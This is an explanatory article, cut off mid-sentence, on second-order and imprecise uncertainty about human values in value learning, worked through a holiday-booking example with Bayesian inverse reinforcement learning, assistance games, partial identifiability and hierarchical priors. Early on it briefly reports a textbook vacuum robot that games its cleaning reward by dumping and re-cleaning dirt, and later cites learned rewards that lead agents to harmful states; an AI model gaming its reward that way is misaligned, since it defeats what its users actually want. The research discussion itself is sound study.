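# Second-order and imprecise uncertainty about human values in value learning systems

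## How machines learn what people want, and what they can be unsure of

Value learning aims to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, chiefly the choices people make, and then act on it. A programmer could instead write the goal down, but this is harder than it seems. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up.

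A value learning system has to learn a reward function, or utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person the system helps. The system starts with many candidate reward functions, called value hypotheses, and a probability for each. Daniel Dewey proposed a design of this kind in 2011. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry, Dewey gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and lets it average over the pool when it compares actions. What the system concludes about a person depends partly on the starting probabilities. If nobody is sure what those should be, it is far from obvious what the system should believe or do, and the rival answers lead to different actions.

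### Booking a holiday for Alice

The following example and its arithmetic are invented for illustration. An assistant has to book a holiday for Alice, who values either adventure (hypothesis H1) or rest (hypothesis H2). It can book a mountain trek, a beach week or a city break, or send her a travel voucher.

| Option | Utility if H1 | Utility if H2 | Expected utility at P(H1) = 0.5 | Expected utility at P(H1) = 0.8 |
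|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trek | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Beach | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| City break | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voucher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before it has seen any evidence about Alice, the assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. This distribution is its prior. The assistant compares the options by their expected utility, which is the utility under H1 times the probability of H1, plus the utility under H2 times the probability of H2. Under the prior, the trek and the beach tie at 5, and the city break is slightly lower.

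Then Alice buys a magazine. She picks one about climbing over one about spas. The assistant's model says that she would do this with probability 0.8 if H1 holds and 0.2 if H2 holds. Those two numbers are the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into a posterior, the distribution the assistant should hold afterwards:

$$P(H_1 \mid \text{magazine}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.8$$

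The trek now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice that of the city break, so the assistant books it. There is still a one-in-five chance that Alice wanted to lie on a beach, in which case the trek is worth nothing to her. Expected utility includes this risk only as part of the average. The city break would have been second best under either hypothesis, with no risk of disaster.

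### Where the likelihood comes from

The 0.8 and 0.2 need a theory of how wants turn into choices. If Alice always picked the option she valued most, a single purchase would settle the matter, but people slip, get distracted and choose in a hurry. The usual theory is noisy rationality: better options are more likely, and the bigger the gap in value, the more reliably the person picks the better one. In the standard formula, the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person with utility function U picks option *a* is

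$$P(a \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and β, the rationality parameter, sets how consistent the person is. With two options it becomes a function of the difference in utility alone, 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(a) − U(b)))). This is the Bradley–Terry model with β written out. Developers of chatbots use the Bradley–Terry model when they train a reward function on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

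Suppose the climbing magazine is worth one unit more to Alice than the spa magazine under H1, and one unit less under H2. Then β ≈ 1.39 gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 above. At β = 0 both probabilities would be 0.5 and the purchase would carry no information; at a very large β they would approach 1 and 0. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. Its value matters a good deal. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained a simulated robot on demonstrations of how to move about a grid, its losses were smallest at an intermediate value of a similar parameter. The robot learned nothing from the demonstrations when the parameter was set for random behaviour, and when it was set for perfect behaviour, the robot could not distinguish between the many reward functions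 for which the same path was best.

The formula also makes assumptions that people break. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces it to independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how much likelier a person is to pick one option than another should not depend on the other options available. Pitis argues that this principle is compelling when options are truly separate but fails when they are similar. For example, if Alice's newsstand adds a second climbing magazine almost identical to the first, the model gives a climbing purchase a probability of 0.89 under H1 and 0.33 under H2, so the same purchase now raises the assistant's probability of H1 only to 0.73. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that people sometimes have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent.

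So a posterior can be wrong because of its likelihood as well as its prior. Most of what follows keeps the likelihood fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, because we are interested in doubt about the prior.

### Two frameworks

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of the usual problem of computing good behaviour from a known reward function. In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner watches an expert act in a series of situations and updates a prior over reward functions, much as the assistant did with its two hypotheses. The utility in the Boltzmann formula becomes the total reward the expert can expect from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The output is a distribution over reward functions, because behaviour alone rarely identifies a single one. Ramachandran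 and Amir give an example with four situations in which at least three quite different reward functions explain what the expert does. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the learner must act on its current posterior, the best plan is the one that is best for the average reward function under that posterior, which is the average shown in the last column of Alice's table. The method was long confined to small problems, and large applications such as route planning in Google Maps have generally kept a single best estimate of the reward. Bajgar and colleagues have since become the first to train a Bayesian learner directly on the raw pixels of Atari games.

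Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over it and learns by watching the human. It learns that the human wants coffee, for example, without coming to want coffee itself. Because the two share a goal, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that inferred a strong preference for staples from this would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that recognizes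 this as a signal that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. An observer who assumes that people always do what is best for them in the moment would misread her choice.

Playing the game well is hard because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) handles more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work, in a version of Minecraft where an assistant helps build a house it has not been shown. With the assistant's help, a simulated person took 158 building actions instead of about 200, and the pair finished more of the house. Computing exact solutions is still impractical in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning over beliefs as intractable while the robot is running, and it gives exact solutions only for problems in which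 a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

Both frameworks take the prior as given. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's reward function comes from a known distribution, and in the assistance game both players know the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer with no view, a prior concentrated near zero where most situations carry little reward, and a prior with two peaks where a few goals matter and the rest hardly matter at all. This advice is workable for a robot in a maze, but it is much less clear what it would mean to get the prior right for a person's values.

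### Four things the assistant might not know

The 0.5 that the assistant began with for Alice can hide quite different predicaments.

The simplest kind of uncertainty is first-order. The assistant does not know which value hypothesis is true, but it has a single probability distribution over the hypotheses and trusts it. Suppose a host knows from years of dinners that half her guests drink red wine and half drink white. She does not know which a new guest drinks, but she can assign a probability of 0.5 to each, and she can ask him. The update from 0.5 to 0.8 addressed this kind of uncertainty.

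To interpret a positive malaria test, a doctor needs to know how common malaria is where the patient lives. Suppose the doctor has not been told whether the patient lives on the coast, where malaria is common, or in the hills, where it is rare. There is a correct prior, but the doctor does not know what it is. This is second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about which distribution is the right one. The assistant would be in the same position if the booking company had two offices, one with mostly adventurous customers and one with mostly tired ones, and the assistant did not know where Alice had signed up. One response is to assign probabilities to the candidate priors too, which makes a hyperprior. Checking the company's records would reduce this uncertainty more directly than looking at Alice's magazines again.

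A woman is about to open a shop that sells something nobody has sold before. She could name a figure for the chance that it survives its first year, but nothing she knows favours 0.3 over 0.5, and no file contains the true figure, so she has no single prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that Bayesians habitually mistake this for the doctor's kind of ignorance. His *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) says that Bayesians picture the believer as a black box containing one exact distribution, even if nobody can read it off. On Levi's own view, the box may contain several distributions, all of them permissible to act on, and a set of distributions (a credal set) represents the belief better than any one of them. This is not a failure of self-knowledge, because someone can see her evidence perfectly clearly and still judge that any exact number would be "unwarranted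 and arbitrary".

One might suspect that the difference is only verbal, but it shows up in choices. Offer the assistant a ticket that pays 1 if H1 is true, at a price of 0.45. On another occasion, with no change in the evidence, offer it a ticket that pays 1 if H2 is true, at the same price. Whatever single probability it gives H1, at least one ticket is worth more than 0.45, so an assistant with one prior, known or unknown, makes a mistake if it refuses both. On Levi's account an assistant with no single prior may refuse each ticket when it comes, because each refusal is best under some permissible distribution, and nothing obliges it to use the same one twice. (If both tickets were on the table together it should buy the pair, which costs 0.90 and pays 1 for certain.)

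In all of these cases, there is a fact about what Alice prefers, and the problem is in the assistant's beliefs about it. But sometimes there may be no single such fact. For example, a man might have a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. He knows both situations well and still ranks neither option above the other. He is not indifferent, since a slightly higher salary would not settle the choice. In *Value uncertainty*, the blogger MichaelA (2020) calls this value conflict and warns that the person himself or others can mistake it for uncertainty and look for the value he "really" holds when he holds both. In other cases, a person may have no preference until somebody asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychological work showing that people often form preferences on the spot. For example, they choose A over B and then rate B higher.

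A learner of the kind described above would have trouble noticing that a person cannot rank her options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that if she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently the next time, and so will look like a person with clear preferences who makes mistakes. If Alice wants both adventure and rest and buys climbing magazines on some days and spa magazines on others, the Boltzmann model will attribute the variation to a low β. The assistant will then go on computing the probability that she is *really* an adventurer. To find out otherwise, it would have to let her answer that she cannot choose. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual comparison data for chatbots do not allow that answer.

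## When the choice of prior decides the answer

Further evidence can often correct an assistant's poor prior. The odds of H1 are its probability divided by that of H2. Each climbing magazine that Alice buys multiplies the assistant's odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, whatever they were before, and each spa magazine divides them by 4. Suppose, in another invented calculation, that one assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for H1 and another, convinced that most people are tired, starts with 0.1. After one climbing magazine, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.31, so the first books the trek and the second books the beach. After five, their probabilities are 0.999 and 0.991, and both book the trek. If H1 is true, eight of Alice's next ten purchases will typically be about climbing and the other two about spas, which multiplies the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. Only an assistant that gave H1 a prior of exactly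 zero would never change its mind.

This works because H1 and H2 predict different purchases. Now add a third hypothesis, H3, that Alice loves reading about mountains but wants to lie on a beach when she goes away. Under H3 she buys the climbing magazine with probability 0.8, just as under H1, but the holidays have the same utilities as under H2. Suppose two assistants both give H2 a prior of 0.5. The first gives H1 0.4 and H3 0.1, while the second gives H1 0.1 and H3 0.4. After Alice buys ten climbing magazines, both assistants give H2 a probability close to zero. The first now gives H1 a probability of 0.8 and books the trek, and the second gives it 0.2 and books the beach. Further climbing magazine purchases would not change either booking, because they are equally likely under H1 and H3.

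Bayes' theorem shows why. For a reward function R and data D,

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D)}$$

The left side is the factor by which the data change the probability of R. If two reward functions give the data the same probability, they have the same right side, so the data change both of their probabilities by the same factor and leave the odds between them where the prior put them. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes. No observation will shift the odds between the two theories, but this does not matter for prediction because they predict the same things. The odds between two such reward functions can matter a great deal, because an AI that maximizes one may act quite differently from an AI that maximizes the other.

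### The feasible set

A reward function is partially identifiable when the available feedback does not single it out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint and calls the set of reward functions that satisfy it the feasible set. The paper tabulates these sets for common kinds of feedback. In the notation below, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions, a trajectory ω is one course of events, J is a policy's expected total reward, and G is the total reward along a trajectory. The right-hand column applies each definition to Alice.

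| Feedback | Feasible set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert: the person's policy π is the best there is | All r for which J(π; r) equals the highest J that any policy achieves | Alice picks the trek from the whole brochure: all functions in which nothing beats the trek |
| Comparison of trajectories: the person picks ω₁ over ω₂ with probability q | All r for which e^G(ω₁; r) / (e^G(ω₁; r) + e^G(ω₂; r)) = q | Alice picks the trek over the city break 80% of the time: all functions in which the trek is worth 1.39 more |
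| Hard preference: ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁ | All r for which G(ω₁; r) ≤ G(ω₂; r) | Alice reports that the trek is at least as good as the city break: all functions that agree |

Several pieces of feedback together leave only the functions that satisfy all of them. If those functions had a total prior probability of 0.25, ruling out everything else multiplies the probability of each by 4, and their proportions stay as they were. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary function from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. In effect, some detail of the algorithm does the work of a prior that nobody chose. (Their own proposal is to prepare for the worst function in the set.)

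The comparison in the middle row reveals more than the hard preference does, even though it allows for mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain that under the Boltzmann model the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart two options are in value, whereas error-free answers reveal only their order. Suppose Alice prefers the trek to the city break and the city break to the beach, which is worth 0 to her. If the trek is worth 10 and the city break 4, a trek with an even chance of a storm that would reduce its value to 0 is worth 5 and beats the city break. If they are worth 4.1 and 4, the risky trek is worth about 2 and loses, although the order of the three holidays is the same.

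The extra information comes from the assumption about mistakes and is lost without it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. If an observer knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, the observer can infer her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. Under an assumption close to the Boltzmann model, the paper derives limits on the error in the inferred reward.

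Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every function in the feasible set makes the trek the best choice, the assistant can book it without knowing which function is true. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data, except error-free comparisons, determine the reward function well enough to compute an optimal policy, as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. In a different environment, this guarantee may not hold. Suppose a traveller can either fly to the mountains or stay at home. A function that gives 10 for the mountains fits her behaviour exactly as well as one that gives 3 for being at the airport and 7 for the mountains, because flying earns 10 under both. If a night train to the mountains then starts running, under the second function she should still fly, because the train earns only 7. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data sources,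 the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one.

A different kind of data can therefore help where more of the same kind would not. For Alice, data on her past holidays would separate H1 from H3. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with a learner that chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, as a robotics lab might vary the weight or friction of the objects that a person handles. The learner first goes through all the available conditions, then repeatedly requests a demonstration under whichever would reveal most about what is still undetermined. It learned a reward that transferred as well as those learned by rival methods, from as few as a fifth as many demonstrations. But some parts of the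 reward may not show up under any of the available conditions, and the starting assumptions still determine what the learner concludes about those parts.

### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the expert turns wants into actions, including how noisily. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function, and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, with all its biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their basic theorem has a one-line proof. Take any reward function at all, and add a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what reward function it receives. The pair fits perfectly. So even if the assistant knew what Alice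 would do in every possible situation, it could not rule out a single reward function, and new environments are no help. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy π given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 for Alice's magazine contain such a prior, which puts all its weight on a Boltzmann planner with β ≈ 1.39. An assistant that doubts those figures can treat pairs as its hypotheses, and its doubt about the likelihood then becomes doubt about a prior.

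Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which here means giving simpler pairs a higher prior, does not rule out absurd pairs, though it is the natural remedy for implausible planners such as one that ignores its input. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Alice might want nothing and act by reflex. She might want, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and do it perfectly. Or she might detest whatever she does and always pick the worst option. Each of these pairs needs only a description of her behaviour and a line or two more, and a program for any other pair that fits must also contain enough to generate her behaviour. The correct pair also has a mirror image, in which Alice's wants are reversed and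 her planner reliably plans for the opposite of them. This pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is nearly the same length.

How simple these pairs are depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, which seems fair, although they set no exact limit for "briefly". They also tried other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the inference work. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd pairs above but admit blends of them.

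The claim that the correct pair is markedly *more* complex than the absurd ones has weaker support, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. They note that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number change what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The correct pair is therefore likely to be complex. But human behaviour is complex too, and the claim depends on how the correct pair compares with the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program generates behaviour from wants and biases, perhaps because brains do, the correct pair could be among the simplest. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where a "law" that merely lists every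 event also fits all the data.

This reply does not rule out the mirror image, which is always nearly as simple as the correct pair. Suppose that reversing the signs lengthens the program by three bits, and that the prior probability halves with each extra bit. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of the correct pair, and no behaviour can change them. An assistant that averages over the two gives each option 8/9 of its true utility minus 1/9 of it, or 7/9, so it still ranks the options correctly. If the mirror image were one bit shorter than the correct pair, the assistant would rank them exactly backwards. It is uncomfortable that the ranking can depend on a bit or two that another programming language might add or remove.

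Evidence other than behaviour could help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and trust her cards. Or she may hope to seduce her opponent, want him to win, and think from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was relying on her cards or his manner, provided they knew what the parts of that reasoning represented. Without such evidence, the system needs what the two call normative assumptions, which concern wants or rationality and cannot be derived from observation. People infer one another's wants every day and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. A system might be able to make such inferences too, but someone would have to supply the assumptions.

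### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A designer's model of human behaviour will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much this matters to a learner that picks the reward function under which the demonstrations are most likely. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They showed that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a nearly correct model can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. For any demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions were the most likely ones, but whose reward function the learner gets badly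 wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions, so it has no limit if the candidates can be arbitrarily far apart. The constructed person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Changing the probability of one exact steering angle barely affects the divergence, because that angle is such a tiny part of the range, but the learner uses only those exact angles to infer the reward.

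Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data set so neatly, as Hong and colleagues say themselves. For better-behaved cases they prove a reassuring bound. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, π* for the person's real policy and π̃ for the model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

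so halving the error in the model halves the ceiling on the squared error in the reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, with c > 0 measuring its strength. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails. In their experiments with grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

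The bound also assumes that the data identify a unique reward function, and so ignores the feasible set. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this assumption and to the way Hong and colleagues measure distance. Under that measure, a function that gives 0.01 to the trek and 0 to the beach is very close to one that does the reverse, though the two lead to opposite choices of holiday. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that compares how reward functions rank policies. By this distance, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error in the reward whenever the observed behaviour is only slightly off. Given unlimited data, a wrong β does no harm, because it rescales the inferred function without changing the ranking. But a tiny error about how strongly the person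 discounts the future can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

Suppose we add to a reward function a bonus for entering each situation and a penalty for leaving it, balanced so that they cancel at the person's discount factor and leave her behaviour unchanged. If the learner's discount factor is off by 0.001 and one of the penalties is 10,000, the cancellation fails by 10, which is as much as an adventurous Alice values the whole trek. The same behaviour then fits two very different reward functions, and the learner must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Nobody would seriously propose a penalty of 10,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of these results, provided the true function stays among them. But such a restriction is itself a prior, because it gives the excluded functions zero probability.

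Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case, so they are compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that ordinary small errors did little damage. But some commonly used methods make larger errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A standard method for learning from comparisons ignores what people expect to happen after the events they are comparing. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people do look ahead and compare single steps, this method learns the long-run value of each situation instead of its reward, even with unlimited data. They describe a small world in which a highly rewarding goal lies beyond an unpleasant intermediate stage. An agent with the learned reward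 function stays in the unpleasant stage forever, which is the worst possible outcome. They designed this world to be sensitive to the mistake, so it does not show how often the mistake would do this much damage elsewhere.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that small errors of another kind can be disastrous. In its simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people value each between 0 and 1 but none at exactly 1. If a training process allows the learned values to differ from human values on even one state, it also allows values whose pursuit leads to the state people value least. In the paper's example, an agent that controls railway switches agrees with people about three of four settings but gives the fourth, a collision, a value of 1. The theorem shows that training can allow such values, but not how probable they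 are, which depends on something like a prior over the values that training produces.

### Why a flat prior is not neutral

Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform, or flat, prior for a designer with no view. But a prior can only be flat over a particular quantity, so the designer still has to choose which one, and there is usually more than one option.

Let *w* be the number of days of rest that Alice would give up for one day of adventure. Suppose the assistant knows only that *w* lies between 0.1 and 10. Leaving H3 aside, it treats values above 1 as H1 and values below 1 as H2. A prior that is flat over *w* gives H1 a probability of (10 − 1)/(10 − 0.1) = 0.91. A prior that is flat over the logarithm of *w* gives 0.5, because 1 is halfway between 0.1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. A prior that is flat over 1/*w*, the number of days of adventure Alice would give up for one day of rest,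 gives 0.09.

| Prior flat over | P(H1) before | P(H1) after | Trek | Beach | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0.91 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 2.9 | Trek |
| log *w* | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 8.0 | Beach |
| 1/*w* | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 9.8 | Beach |

The city break is worth 4 throughout. One could defend using the logarithm because it treats adventure and rest alike. This is a sensible reason, but it amounts to an opinion about Alice. The answer also depends on the limits set on *w*. If *w* could be as high as 1,000, a flat prior over its logarithm would give H1 a probability of 0.75. Lists of hypotheses have the same problem. If the assistant lists mountain adventure and sea adventure separately, next to rest, a flat prior gives adventure a probability of two-thirds. A preference for simpler hypotheses isn't neutral either, since Armstrong and Mindermann note that two programming languages can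 assign complexities that differ by an arbitrarily large constant, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

After a second spa magazine, the assistant with the flat prior over *w* would switch to the beach. But suppose *w* had set the odds between H1 and H3, which Alice's magazine purchases can't distinguish. Then an assistant with a flat prior over *w* and one with a flat prior over 1/*w* would keep booking different holidays, however many magazines she bought.

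## Putting a prior on the prior

An assistant that cannot choose between a prior of 0.3 and a prior of 0.7 can give each of them a probability and carry on as before. This makes a hierarchical Bayesian model. At the top is the hyperprior η, a probability distribution over priors. The model supposes that chance picks a prior θ from the hyperprior and then a reward function R from that prior, and that the person's behaviour D depends on R:

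$$\theta \sim \eta, \qquad R \sim P(R \mid \theta), \qquad D \sim P(D \mid R)$$

The assistant sees only the behaviour and reasons backwards to the rest. For a concrete case, take the booking company with two offices. Suppose that 70% of the northern office's customers are adventurous and 30% of the southern office's, and that the assistant, not knowing where Alice signed up, gives each office a probability of 0.5. (These numbers are invented, like all the calculations about the company below.)

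### The collapse

Before the assistant sees any evidence, its overall probability that Alice is adventurous is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The trek and the beach tie at 5, as they did for an assistant with a plain prior of 0.5.

Then Alice buys the climbing magazine. A southern customer does this with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and a northern one with probability 0.62. Since the offices started with equal weights, their weights become 0.38 and 0.62. Within each office the assistant also updates its view of Alice, to 0.24/0.38 = 0.632 if she is southern and 0.56/0.62 = 0.903 if she is northern. The weighted average is 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.8, the same result as with the plain prior.

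This is no accident of the numbers. Write P̄ for the average prior. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$\sum_\theta \eta(\theta) \sum_R P(R \mid \theta)\,R(a) = \sum_R \bar P(R)\,R(a), \qquad \bar P(R) = \sum_\theta \eta(\theta)\,P(R \mid \theta)$$

so the hyperprior affects the decision only through P̄. Evidence does not change this. After the data D, each prior θ has a new weight and yields its own posterior, and the overall probability of R is the sum of their products:

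$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_\theta \frac{\eta(\theta)\,P(D \mid \theta)}{P(D)} \cdot \frac{P(R \mid \theta)\,P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \theta)} = \frac{\bar P(R)\,P(D \mid R)}{P(D)}$$

The term P(D | θ) cancels, and what remains is Bayes' theorem applied to P̄. For one person and one decision, then, an assistant that maximizes expected utility behaves identically with a hyperprior and with its average. People sometimes expect an assistant that is unsure of its prior to be more cautious, or to change its mind faster. This one does neither. (Decision rules that use the second-order weights in a non-linear way can escape the result.)

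The proof needs one assumption, that the evidence depends on θ only through what Alice wants. A note recording which office she used would violate this assumption. Before the magazine, the note would let the assistant book the trek for a northern Alice and the beach for a southern one. This raises the expected value from 5 to 7 for either office, so the note is worth 2. After the magazine, the note is worth nothing because the trek is the best choice for both offices. An assistant that had stored only the number 0.5 could not have calculated either value of the note.

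### What one customer reveals about the next

Ben signs up at the same office as Alice, but the assistant doesn't know which office that is. Alice's magazine has raised the probability that it is the northern office to 0.62, so the assistant's probability that Ben is adventurous is 0.38 × 0.3 + 0.62 × 0.7 = 0.548, before he has bought anything. An assistant that treated its customers as separate draws from a fixed prior of 0.5 would still assign him 0.5. For a single customer considered alone, the hyperprior is equivalent to that fixed prior, but across customers it lets evidence about one change the prediction for another.

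A company with one office could have any share *s* of adventurous customers. A convenient hyperprior over *s* is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which behaves like a memory of *a* adventurous and *b* tired customers. If the company then finds out what *n* real customers wanted, and *k* of them wanted adventure, the probability that the next one does is

$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose that nine of the first ten customers turned out to be adventurous, and that Ben, the eleventh, buys a spa magazine.

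| Hyperprior over *s* | First customer | Ben, before his magazine | Ben, after it | Booking for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which is flat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.56 | Trek |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Beach |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 | Beach |
| Certain that *s* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Beach |

All four assistants would have treated the first customer the same. They differ in how much they learn from ten customers about an eleventh, which is determined by the sum a + b. The same arithmetic applies to one person whose wants change from trip to trip. If Alice wants adventure on a share *s* of her holidays, her past trips take the place of the earlier customers. But if she has one settled preference, a magazine moves the assistant's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 in every row of the table.

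Other customers can also supply evidence that Alice's purchases can't. However many climbing magazines she buys, her purchases don't distinguish H1 from H3, the hypothesis that she likes reading about mountains but wants to lie on a beach. But suppose 20 earlier buyers of these magazines reported which holiday they had enjoyed, and 16 named a trek. With a flat hyperprior over the share of such readers who want treks, the probability that a new one does is 17/22, or 0.77. Without those reports, sales data from any number of customers would leave the relative probability of H1 and H3 where the hyperprior put it. Observing more people doesn't help rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs of reward function and planner either, because those pairs fit everybody's behaviour perfectly.

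### A hierarchy for demonstrators

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) models a single demonstrator with a prior over reward functions and another over the rationality parameter β, rather than fixing β in advance. A companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), adds a hyperprior over both priors so that the system can learn from several demonstrations with different goals. These demonstrations might come from one expert doing different tasks or from several experts who want different things from the same task.

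Their simplest algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a candidate prior over reward functions and a candidate prior over β from the hyperprior.
2. For each demonstrator, draw a reward function and a β from those priors.
3. Work out how someone with that reward function and that β would act, and how probable this makes what the demonstrator did.
4. Multiply these probabilities across all the demonstrators.
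5. Repeat many times, and weight each draw by its product.

The weighted draws approximate the posterior over priors, and averaging the reward functions drawn for one demonstrator estimates what that demonstrator wants. The multiplication in step 4 lets one person's behaviour influence the estimate for another. It also makes the method slow, because a draw gets a large weight only if it fits every demonstrator's behaviour. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf make the rewards in each function add up to 1 to separate their scale from β. Otherwise, doubling every reward and halving β would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

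They were not happy with the Boltzmann formula, which they call awkward and hard to justify, and they offer an alternative. The system first infers a policy from each demonstration. It then calculates how far that policy would fall short of the best one under each candidate reward function, and a prior over the size of the shortfall favours the functions under which it is small. For a finite set of reward functions with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected error in the estimated values is at most

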